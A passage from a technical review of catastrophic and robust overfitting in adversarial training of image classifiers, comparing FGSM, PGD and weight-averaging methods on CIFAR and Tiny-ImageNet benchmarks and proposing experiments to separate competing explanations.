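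The flat loss also conflicts with other observations of collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled as robustness disappeared, so the loss on the training attack presumably fell considerably. This matters because the shortcut view requires collapse to lower the training loss, whereas on Pan's account collapse makes no difference to it. Label smoothing may explain part of the disagreement, since it limits how much a network can reduce its loss by giving confident answers.

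### Three informal propositions

Pan calls a direction $v$ in weight space *blind* if moving along it hardly changes the training loss $L$ but sharply changes the robustness $R$:

$$|L(w+\alpha v)-L(w)|\le a\,\alpha,\qquad |R(w+\alpha v)-R(w)|\ge b\,\alpha,\qquad b\gg a$$

In the interpolation test, $b$ was about ten times $a$, with each change measured relative to the function's own level. Pan draws three conclusions and calls them informal.

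The first is that training does not pull the weights back when they move along $v$. The expected movement along $v$ in one update is $-\eta\,\nabla L\cdot v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and this is at most about $\eta a$. Random noise from the batches can therefore make the weights drift along $v$. As an example, Pan suggests a change to the last layer that increases the lead of the correct class without changing any prediction, since the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes as that lead grows. This example does not fit Pan's own training runs, which use label smoothing. The smoothed loss penalises a probability above 64% for the correct class, so the gradient does not vanish.

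The second proposition, on averaging, assumes that the displacement along blind directions is stationary and has no persistent bias. According to Pan, its mean square then grows in proportion to the number of updates $T$, while the mean square of its running average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. These two statements describe different processes. A displacement that grows in this way is a random walk, and the mean square of its running average also grows, at about a third of the walk's own. The $1/T$ law holds for displacements that fluctuate independently around a fixed point, but those do not grow.

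The EMA certainly delays collapse. If the trained weights jumped to a collapsed state and stayed there, the average would need about 1,800 to 3,200 updates to cover 60 to 80% of the distance, or roughly five to eight epochs with batches of 128. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the trained weights. In the other seven, it did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the trained weights in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing. The average sometimes lasts longer than this delay alone can explain, but it does not reliably prevent collapse.

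Pan's third proposition is that resetting the weights to their average is safe. If the current and average weights differ mainly in blind directions, the reset barely changes the training loss and restores most of the robustness. This follows from the interpolation test as long as the average is still robust.

The average does not stay robust in plain FGSM training. Pan acknowledges that the drift there has a persistent bias that moves the average too, and resets gave only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the benchmark's 37.3% without them. This is a problem for the theory, because the interpolation test used plain FGSM. A persistent bias means that something pushes the weights in one direction, which random noise would not do. The timing also suggests a bias, since all three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, and random drift should produce more scattered dates. The flat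 path may explain why training does not return to the robust weights, but another process, perhaps one from the earlier sections, has to explain why it leaves them.

### Resetting when robustness drops

Pan therefore designed a different training method for the resets to protect. It trains on clean images and penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked ones:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{c_1(t)}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+c_2(t)\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

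The vectors $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, and the matrices $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ stack these vectors for a batch of $B$ images. CE is the cross-entropy with label smoothing. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Both penalties grow stronger during training. Each update needs three forward passes. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD training.

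After every epoch, Pan's rule compares accuracy under PGD-10 on the benchmark's held-out images, $p_t$, with the best value so far:

$$w\leftarrow\bar w\quad\text{if}\quad \max_{s\le t}p_s-p_t>8\ \text{percentage points}$$

At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run may have no more than five resets. Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. Control experiments support this threshold and show that the reset itself causes the recovery.

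Across four seeds on CIFAR-10, the method averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and no collapse. NuAT, the best earlier single-step method in Pan's comparison, had 50.10%. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method reached 27.15% and LIET reached 26.64%. On Tiny-ImageNet, they reached 20.47% and 19.88%. No resets occurred on either of these two datasets in the reported runs, so the gains there come from the training loss. Pan tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each dataset and compared the settings by their AutoAttack accuracy on the test set. Part of the half-point lead on CIFAR-100 could therefore come from choosing a setting that happened to do well on that test set.

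Four runs without a collapse are also limited evidence that the method prevents collapse. If each run collapses with probability $p$, all four survive with probability $(1-p)^4$. This is 5% when $p$ is 53%, so Pan notes that the results are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Two of the four runs without resets collapsed, and at that rate all four runs would survive by chance about 6% of the time.

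The results for individual seeds weaken the evidence further. Resets occurred in only one of the four protected runs. One seed that collapsed without the rule survived with it, but no reset took place, so the rule cannot have saved that run. Pan mentions that even adding extra measurements can alter the random numbers and change which seeds collapse. When that seed collapsed without the rule, AutoAttack accuracy on the test images fell to 7.6%, but PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59.2%, so a rule based on held-out PGD-10 accuracy would not have triggered a reset.

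## Does a stronger training attack make training stable?

Using more attack steps largely prevents sudden collapse at the usual budget of 8/255, but it doesn't remove all the instability, so weak one-step attacks can't be the only cause. Networks trained with PGD still lose robustness gradually, and at larger budgets they can also collapse if the attack steps are too long.

### Robust overfitting under PGD

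Rice and colleagues trained networks with PGD and continued long after robustness on new images had peaked. On the first three datasets in the table, the attack took ten steps of size 2/255. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy on test images at any epoch, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
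| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet run continued training a published model with a five-step attack, and its results were very noisy. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%. Clean accuracy usually rises during catastrophic overfitting, so even this severe loss looks like a different failure.

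In the CIFAR-10 run, robustness peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. The training attack still worked, but the network had learned to resist it only on its training images. A stronger attack does not obviously help with that.

Single-step training can decline in the same way. With a step of 10/255, FGSM with a random start eventually collapsed. Rice and colleagues prevented the collapse by shortening the step to 7/255, but robust accuracy still fell 6.1 points, from 46.3% to 40.2%, compared with a drop of 8.2 points for PGD.

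Early stopping is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the weights that were most robust on them. For an 18-layer residual network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on test images, almost the same as the 53.3% of the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images worked no better than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness also declined as training continued. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by another classifier clearly improved the results, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

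Early stopping also affects comparisons between methods. Much of the large advantage that TRADES seemed to have over PGD training came from stopping at the right time. TRADES, a multi-step method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, while the best PGD checkpoint reached 56.8%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

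A short training schedule can make the decline look smaller than it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 48.8% at the best checkpoint to 48.2% at the end. They did not cut the learning rate until epoch 100 of 110, which left ten epochs for robust overfitting to develop, compared with a hundred in Rice and colleagues' experiment.

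### Collapse with more than one step

At 8/255, adding attack steps seems to prevent sudden collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) compared FGSM with PGD-7 over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and only the FGSM run collapsed. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that even two steps were enough on the same dataset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, FGSM with a random start ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while PGD-10 lost less than a point on either.

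A stronger attack may also repair a collapsed network. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes an earlier method that switches from FGSM to PGD when it detects a collapse, and switches back once the network has recovered. Replacing FGSM with a different one-step attack is not enough. In the same paper, a network trained with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the decision boundary, also collapsed. DeepFool's perturbations shrank until they had no effect, whereas FGSM's overshoot the weak points.

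Multi-step training is less reliable at a perturbation budget of 16/255. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 sometimes ended with poor robust accuracy. Setting the smallest components of the input gradient to zero prevented this and gave about 28% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw two-step training collapse at large budgets, as did de Jorge and colleagues.

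He et al. varied the number of steps and their length separately, again at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. When each step was 12/255 or longer, adding steps did not prevent robust accuracy from falling almost to zero. With the number of steps fixed, increasing their length first made the network more robust, then led to robust overfitting and finally to collapse.

Their settings made collapse more likely than usual. For their FGSM runs, they had switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so that collapse would occur reliably, and apart from the attack, they changed little for the PGD runs. They also scored each run by its lowest robust accuracy in the second half of training, so a network that collapsed and then recovered still counted as a failure. The threshold of 12/255 may therefore not apply to ordinary training.

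The curved loss from the earlier example shows why adding steps can be useless. Along the attack direction, the loss was $0.4+0.28t-0.04t^2$, with $t$ in intensity levels, and it peaked at 0.89 when $t$ was 3.5. Suppose that PGD takes steps of seven levels:

1. The first step goes from 0 to 7, where the loss is 0.4 again and the slope has changed sign.
2. The second step therefore goes back to 0.
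3. The attack moves between these two points forever and never finds the error between them.

Two hundred steps of two levels each would do no better than two, because the attack ends up alternating between 2 and 4, where the loss is 0.80 and 0.88 and the network misclassifies the image. A real attack changes thousands of pixel values, which would rarely all reverse direction at once. But adding steps of the same length does not make the linear approximation within each step more accurate.

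PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 is therefore stronger than FGSM because it takes more steps and because each step is shorter, and the shorter steps may matter more for stability. This would also explain why He and colleagues could not prevent collapse by starting each FGSM step from a seven-step PGD perturbation, since the last step was still as long as the whole perturbation budget.

### A comparison under one protocol

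Pan and Yao's benchmark, the source of the training times given earlier, also compares robustness. It uses the same network, number of epochs, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing for every method, with no extra data. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over three seeds, of accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, for the checkpoints that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. FGSM-AT is plain FGSM training from a zero start.

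| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT-WA | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
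| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| FGSM-AT | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

Whether the single-step method LIET outperforms PGD on CIFAR-10 depends on which of the two PGD rows it is compared with. LIET is 5.7 points ahead of PGD-AT but 0.5 points behind PGD-AT-WA, which adds weight averaging.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they cannot have used it for the PGD-AT row, because the benchmark lists PGD-AT-WA separately. The memory measurements support this. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT used 0.09 GB less than both PGD-AT-WA and the simplest single-step methods, most likely because it ran without the averaged copy of the weights. PGD-AT-WA is therefore the fair comparison for the single-step methods.

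In that comparison, PGD has little advantage in robustness. Its lead over LIET on CIFAR-10 is larger than variation between seeds would explain. On CIFAR-100 it leads by only 0.3 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet LIET leads by 0.1 points, so either difference could be due to chance. LIET took less than half as long to train on all three datasets. Pan's later single-step method matches PGD-AT-WA on CIFAR-10 and is slightly ahead on the other two datasets, though the earlier reservation about how Pan chose its settings applies here too.

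Averaging makes a much bigger difference to PGD than the choice between PGD and a good single-step method. It adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark, whose learning rate changes smoothly. Rice and colleagues found that smooth schedules gave less robust best checkpoints than a sudden cut in the learning rate, so averaging may be making up for the smooth schedule. Wang and colleagues used sudden cuts and no averaging in their PGD-10 run, and its best checkpoint was only 1.7 points below the benchmark's averaged PGD. Other settings differed too, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

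The benchmark cannot isolate the effect of adding steps because it includes no version of PGD with fewer steps. The closest comparison is between PGD-AT-WA and FGSM-AT, since neither adds a penalty or a special starting point. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 13 points, but much of it probably comes from the collapse of FGSM-AT rather than from its weaker training examples. Mehouachi and Jabari trained with FGSM under the same protocol, adding a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs. The two runs that did not collapse reached 49.3%, about one point below PGD-AT-WA.

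### How a collapse disappears from the results

The third run in that experiment did collapse. At epoch 37, its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 47% to 16%. The protocol selected the earlier checkpoint from epoch 33, which scored 39.2% under AutoAttack. The published result for the three runs is 46.0 ± 5.9%. No run scored near 46%, and the figure makes the method look mediocre, although it worked well in two runs and failed in one.

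Pan and Yao's result for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 has the same pattern. Two runs near 46% and one near 37%, which is about FGSM-AT's score, would produce its mean and standard deviation. For ELLE, the earlier calculation implies that one run had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

A small standard deviation doesn't prove that training is stable either. FGSM-AT varies by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, but when Pan repeated it under the same protocol, all three seeds collapsed around epoch 20. The spread is small because all the seeds fail at about the same time. The benchmark's 37.3% must come from weights saved before or soon after such a collapse, which means about four fifths of the training was wasted.

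Sometimes a collapse doesn't appear in the reported results. Mehouachi and Jabari mention in a note that their method collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, after the epoch from which the protocol took its checkpoint. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both the best and last checkpoints. In their CIFAR-10 results, GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack is 39.3% at its best checkpoint and 0% at its last.

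Choosing the best checkpoint is legitimate when the aim is one robust network, and early stopping does this. But it suits robust overfitting better than collapse, because PGD training has nearly finished learning anything useful when its robustness peaks, while a run that collapses at epoch 20 has barely started. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides the collapse, so an unstable method appears only less robust.

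Weight averaging can also hide a collapse. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, the protocol keeps either the current or the averaged weights, whichever do better on the held-out images. In the seven CIFAR-10 runs where only the trained weights collapsed, the benchmark could therefore report a robust network even though the network being trained had lost its robustness. If the curves cover all 21 methods and three seeds, the 11 collapsed runs that Pan counted are about one in six.

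The selection rule has the opposite weakness when gradient masking raises accuracy under PGD-10 without making the network more robust, because it then favours the masked checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' method scored 52.4% under PGD-10 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of 14 points, compared with 4.6 for PGD-AT-WA.

NuAT shows that stability on one dataset may not carry over to another. Under AutoAttack, it was the best single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 25.4% under PGD-10 but 14.4% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had learned poorly even on clean images, classifying only 26.6% of them correctly, compared with 48.1% for PGD-AT-WA.

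Three seeds are also too few to detect occasional failures. A method that collapses in one run out of five shows no collapse in three runs 51% of the time ($0.8^3$).

### Separating the number of steps from their length

On this evidence, more attack steps mainly make training more reliable. With short steps at 8/255, PGD training rarely if ever collapses, and PGD-AT-WA varied by less than 0.2 points between seeds on all three datasets. Extra steps add at most about a point of robustness over single-step methods that stay stable. They don't prevent robust overfitting, for which early stopping and weight averaging are more useful, and they don't reliably prevent collapse when each step is long.

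Nobody has yet tested under ordinary training conditions whether the protection comes from taking short steps or from taking many. Researchers could separate the two factors at 16/255, where collapse is common, by training with attacks of one step of 16 levels, two of 8, four of 4 and eight of 2. Each of these attacks can just reach the edge of the budget. They would then repeat the training with twice as many steps of the same length. The runs should use normal weight decay and no additional penalties. At the final epoch, the researchers should test both the current and the averaged weights with AutoAttack on training and test images, because a loss of robustness on the training images would distinguish collapse from robust overfitting.

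Each of the eight settings would need about 20 seeds. If none of 20 runs collapses, the true collapse rate is below 14% with 95% confidence, but with only three runs the bound would be 63%. If networks collapse because the attack fails on a curved loss, the collapse rate should fall as the steps get shorter and change little when the number of steps doubles. If networks still collapse with sixteen steps of two levels, a weak training attack cannot be the whole cause, and the alternation between attack and update or the drift of the weights would have to explain the rest.

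## What fails first when robustness collapses?

The explanations imply different orders of events. If the loss becomes too curved for a one-step attack, the attack should weaken before robustness falls. If the network learns a shortcut, it should already be using traces of the attack when robustness falls. If the weights drift, they should leave the robust region with little change in the training loss. Most researchers measure robustness only once per epoch, which is not often enough to distinguish these cases. Three groups have tracked a collapse more closely, and in each case the one-step attack stopped pointing in a useful direction before or while robustness fell.

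### One collapse, batch by batch

In the plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 described earlier, Pan saved the trained weights and their moving average every 100 batches. The collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints, when the trained network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% and its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed in a harmful direction. The rise in clean accuracy fits this, because robust training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and training on harmless perturbations doesn't.

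The averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. This is expected because the average moves only about 5% of the way to new weights in 100 updates.

Pan then repeated the training with more frequent checkpoints. Robustness fell over about 75 batches. Before that, the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, while PGD-10 accuracy had not yet dropped. The length of this decline is uncertain. In the first run, the cosine was still 0.82 no more than 100 batches before the collapse. Pan also smoothed the curves that show the longer decline, which can make a sudden drop look like a gradual one that started earlier.

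*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* followed another FGSM run on the same dataset, with larger batches and 196 of them per epoch. The researchers restarted training shortly before the collapse and measured the network's accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM perturbation:

1. Up to batch 140, the network was robust, and longer perturbations did more harm than shorter ones.
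2. From batch 140 to 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. Accuracy rose at all three lengths along the FGSM direction, to almost the same level, so by then no step along that direction did much harm. The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary shrank.
3. After batch 392, the input gradients grew quickly, and accuracy at 20% of the perturbation began to fall. Short steps now did more harm than long ones.

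The dip in the loss at the full FGSM step, which is central to much of the curvature evidence, therefore formed only after robustness had collapsed. Kim and colleagues blamed the collapse on the step's fixed size, not its direction. But in the second stage of this run, changing the step size would hardly have helped, because the direction was harmless. Methods that adapt the step size may still prevent a collapse by acting earlier.

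The same stage may explain why, in Pan's results, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the cosine declined, even though PGD-10 defeated the network. An attack with few steps has little chance to correct a bad initial direction. Anyone who used the weaker three-step attack to check for a collapse would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

Robustness can also collapse without the dip. In the DeepFool training described earlier, where the perturbations shrank until they had no effect, robustness disappeared slowly, between about epochs 36 and 65, and longer perturbations along the attack direction remained more harmful than shorter ones. The attack stopped working in both kinds of training, and the shape of the loss afterwards depended on how the attack had failed.

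### The images that fail first

Pan also tracked 1,000 held-out images through the collapse, attacking each with PGD-10 from the same random starting point at every checkpoint. An image counted as lost when the attack succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images on which the network withstood the attack at first, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. The drop in average accuracy is therefore the steepest part of a longer process.

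The images that failed early had smaller margins, where the margin is how far the network's raw score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score. Their median margin on the clean image was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others. The order of failure depended partly on the images themselves. In a second, independently trained network, images failed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the margins in one network helped to predict the order in the other.

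This pattern does not favour any of the explanations. If an attack gradually shrinks every image's margin, the smallest margins reach zero first, whatever is making the network vulnerable. The result is also separate from Zhao and colleagues' finding that strong perturbations of low-confidence training images can trigger a collapse, because Pan's images were not in the training set and their failure cannot have caused one.

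When a network's robustness collapses, it loses more margin on some images than on others. Pan compared which images survived AutoAttack in different networks. Healthy networks had largely similar rankings of image difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, but for a collapsed network the correlation was only 0.39. The images it still classified correctly under attack were not simply the ones that are usually easiest.

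*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared a network's features before and after a collapse in single-step training, and found that the network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Similarly, in the experiment where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a pattern to each class, the collapsed network stopped using the rest of the image. Neither comparison is detailed enough to establish whether the network lost these features before or after its robustness fell.

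### Which warning comes earliest?

Teymourian and colleagues compared several possible warning signals in one FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The table shows when each signal began to change and whether computing it requires extra passes beyond plain FGSM training.

| Signal | First change | Extra passes? |
|---|---|---|
| PertAlign (cosine between the gradients at the two ends of the attack step) | About batch 3,775 | No |
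| Gradient alignment (the same cosine, but for a random step) | About batch 3,775 | Yes |
| ELLE's measure of nonlinearity | About batch 3,775 | Yes |
| Share of attacks that lower the loss | After batch 3,825 | No |
| Difference between outputs on clean and attacked images | After batch 3,825 | No |

The three signals that changed early all measure curvature. ELLE's measure has no fixed range and peaked much later, so it is harder to use as a warning. The two late signals measure the attack's effect on the network's outputs. Abnormal examples, on which the attack lowers the loss, are therefore a poor early warning.

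PertAlign gave about 50 batches' warning of collapse, much less than the 200 to 300 in Pan's smoothed curves. In a run that collapsed, recovered and collapsed again, it fell and rose with robustness. It can drop to about 0.7 in healthy runs on residual networks, so an alarm would need a threshold below 0.7.

An earlier change in curvature does not by itself prove that curvature causes the collapse. The cosine can change gradually, but accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 left after the strongest attack, and this margin shrinks by 0.02 per batch. Accuracy on that image stays the same for 50 batches, although its robustness has been declining since the first. A fairer test of which changes first would compare the cosine with the average margin under PGD.

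A log with one reading per epoch can easily miss all of this. The standard training set has 50,000 images, so with batches of 128 an epoch lasts 391 batches, and Teymourian and colleagues' tenth epoch would run from about batch 3,520 to 3,910. The warning and the separation of the two accuracies both fall within that epoch. Under Pan and Yao's protocol, which Pan follows, an epoch has about 383 batches, so a decline lasting 200 to 300 batches and the 75-batch drop after it can fit inside one epoch.

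Some readings would happen to fall during the decline, but a log containing only accuracies would still show nothing unusual, because PGD-10 accuracy has not yet dropped at that point. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no better as a warning sign, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. Statistical signs of instability in the epoch logs, such as growing variance, appeared before only 3 of 11 collapses.

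Pan reports a possible warning much earlier in batch-by-batch measurements. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. Its fluctuations then grow, and successive readings become more alike. In the 3,000 batches (nearly eight epochs) before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between attack directions rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and the correlation between successive readings rose from about 0.7 to 0.88.

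Slower recovery alone cannot account for these numbers. In the simplest model, each deviation is $\rho$ times the previous one plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the deviations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Raising $\rho$ from 0.71 to 0.88 increases this by a factor of only about 2.2. The rest of the increase must come from stronger noise or from the cosine's final fall, which would raise both statistics even if the system had not slowed down. Critical slowing down would also fit Pan's theory badly, because it implies that a force pulling the network back was weakening, while the theory holds that training exerts almost no pull in the harmful directions.

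No signal tested so far detects every failure. In the run by Pan where robustness collapsed on the test images but not on the held-out ones, the cosine also ended at a healthy 0.85.

### Putting the weights back

If weight drift causes the collapse, moving the weights back should prevent it. Pan tested this mostly with the penalty-based method described earlier. Without resets, that method collapsed in two of four runs. The scores below are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

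In the clearest control, Pan reset the weights to their average at epoch 18, without waiting for a drop in robustness. Without a reset, the run had collapsed in the next epoch, but this time it finished at 50.0%, close to the 50.6% it reached when a drop triggered the resets. The run therefore didn't need the detector to survive, but it may have survived by luck, because any change to the weights alters the rest of training, and about half the runs with this method seem to survive. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction would have helped test this.

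Timing mattered in another pair of runs, which were identical up to epoch 18. The network recovered when Pan's rule reset it after the first bad epoch, but when a less sensitive threshold delayed the first reset by one epoch, the run ended at 7.9%. Pan concludes that the average was already contaminated by then. But in one epoch the average moves only about 17% of the way towards the new weights, and in the earlier interpolation test on plain FGSM, most of the robustness survived until 60 to 80% of the way along. Either the weights had moved much further in this run, or the reset network was still close enough to the edge to collapse again.

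Pan also tried pulling the weights towards their average throughout training. Every eight updates, the method compared the predictions of the current and averaged networks, and pulled harder the more they disagreed. At the weaker setting, four of five runs ended above 50% and one ended at 7.1%. If half of all runs survive without this method, at least four of five would survive by chance 19% of the time.

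A pull 2.5 times as strong gave 8.2% in a single run. Pan argues that it destroyed training by also undoing useful learning, which is plausible because a network has to move away from its average to improve. But the runs that collapsed without any pull ended at about 7.5%, so this one may have collapsed in the same way.

Resets fail on plain FGSM because the average drifts too, and the continuous pull did even worse, ending at 0%. With no limit on their number, resets occurred 68 times in 100 epochs. The penalties in Pan's method seem to weaken whatever pushes the weights in a harmful direction on plain FGSM. The curvature view can explain this, since the penalties also favour a smoother loss.

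None of these resets can tell the three explanations apart, because returning to earlier weights also restores the earlier curvature and removes any shortcut learned since. A successful reset shows that the network was still recoverable, whichever explanation is correct.

Pan ran a more selective test, restoring only some of the weights after a collapse. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random 20% lowered accuracy further. Pan concludes that the damage is spread throughout the network, which seems to contradict the evidence that shortcuts are mainly in the early layers.

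The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Eight large convolutions in the later layers account for 58% of the squared change, but they also contain roughly nine tenths of the network's weights. The average squared change per weight must therefore have been several times larger in the rest of the network, which includes the early layers. Choosing arrays by total change favours the large late ones, so this test may have left most of the early layers as they were.

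### Could these be stages of one process?

The explanations fit together if each covers a different part of the collapse. First, the loss becomes more curved, which easily learned but fragile features can cause, at least in the altered images of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. The one-step attack then no longer points in a useful direction, so the network trains on images that are barely harder than clean ones. Robustness disappears, starting with the images that have the smallest margins. The training loss hardly changes, so training does not return the weights to a robust state. Finally, the network adapts to the perturbations it keeps receiving. The loss dips at the full step, and the network increasingly predicts labels from the attack's perturbations, which He and colleagues also saw develop mainly after the collapse.

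The start of this sequence has the least support. The batch-level records establish that the attack weakens early, but they do not identify what weakens it. One could test this by branching a single run. Researchers would save a plain FGSM run about 500 batches before its collapse, including the state of the optimiser, and continue from that point with the same batches in six ways:

1. Continue with FGSM unchanged.
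2. Train with PGD-10 for 500 batches, then return to FGSM.
3. Aim each one-step attack at a random wrong class, so that the perturbation reveals little about the correct one.
4. Reset the weights to their average once, then continue with FGSM.
5. Move the weights by the same distance in a random direction, then continue with FGSM.
6. Train on clean images only.

They would repeat this with about 20 seeds and record how many updates pass before robustness falls by half. Every ten batches, they would also measure PertAlign and the average margin under PGD-10, as well as how often the network predicts a random label after an FGSM step computed for that label.

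If training on clean images destroys robustness as quickly as the collapse does, the failure of the attack is enough to explain the loss. If the collapse instead begins with a shortcut, the response to random labels should rise before PertAlign drops, and the third branch should stay stable even when its attacks are as strong as FGSM's. The second branch tests the drift view. If the network collapses almost as soon as FGSM returns, its weights must have kept moving towards the collapse while the attack was working. A long delay would mean that the failing attack had been pushing the weights towards it. If a random move postpones the collapse for as long as a reset does, the average offers no special protection.

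## Do the findings carry over to large vision and language models?

Most of the evidence on sudden collapse comes from small image classifiers trained with one-step attacks. Developers of large vision and language models normally use attacks of several short steps, which rarely cause collapse even in small networks. The cost of adversarial training at scale is therefore much better documented than its instability.

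### How far compute alone can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with compute. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss.

The compute for a TRADES update with a ten-step attack can be measured in forward passes. Each attack step takes the equivalent of two, one for the forward pass and one for a backward pass that computes only the input gradient, so ten steps take 20. TRADES also compares predictions on clean and attacked images, which adds one clean pass during the attack, two forward passes for the loss, and the equivalent of four for the backward pass over both versions. The total is 27, nine times the three that an ordinary update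 takes.

For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training images, they found that training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations. Using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 27 forward passes would take 54 operations per weight for each image if each pass used every weight once. But a convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image, about 146 times on average in this architecture, which brings the total to $54\times146$, or about 7,900. Language models use each weight once per token (a word or part of a word), so the usual estimate for training them without attacks is $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of tokens.

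Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted the loss on attacked test images with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but more compute does not reduce $E$. Both $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. When three members of the team classified the images that had fooled their best network, the results implied that humans would correctly classify about 90% of the whole attacked test set.

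That network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, compared with an earlier record of 71.1%, and took a little over $10^{21}$ operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching humans would take about $10^{30}$ operations. The exponent is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates roughly a billionfold beyond their largest run, but the conclusion that more compute alone is impractical does not depend on its exact value.

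The study provides little evidence about collapse, because every run used ten short attack steps, but it provides more about robust overfitting. The runs behind the formula used nearly every synthetic image only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise individual images. They still overfitted when the synthetic images were poor, and worse images led to earlier overfitting. Fresh data therefore helps only if it resembles the real images closely enough.

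### Training on ImageNet and larger datasets

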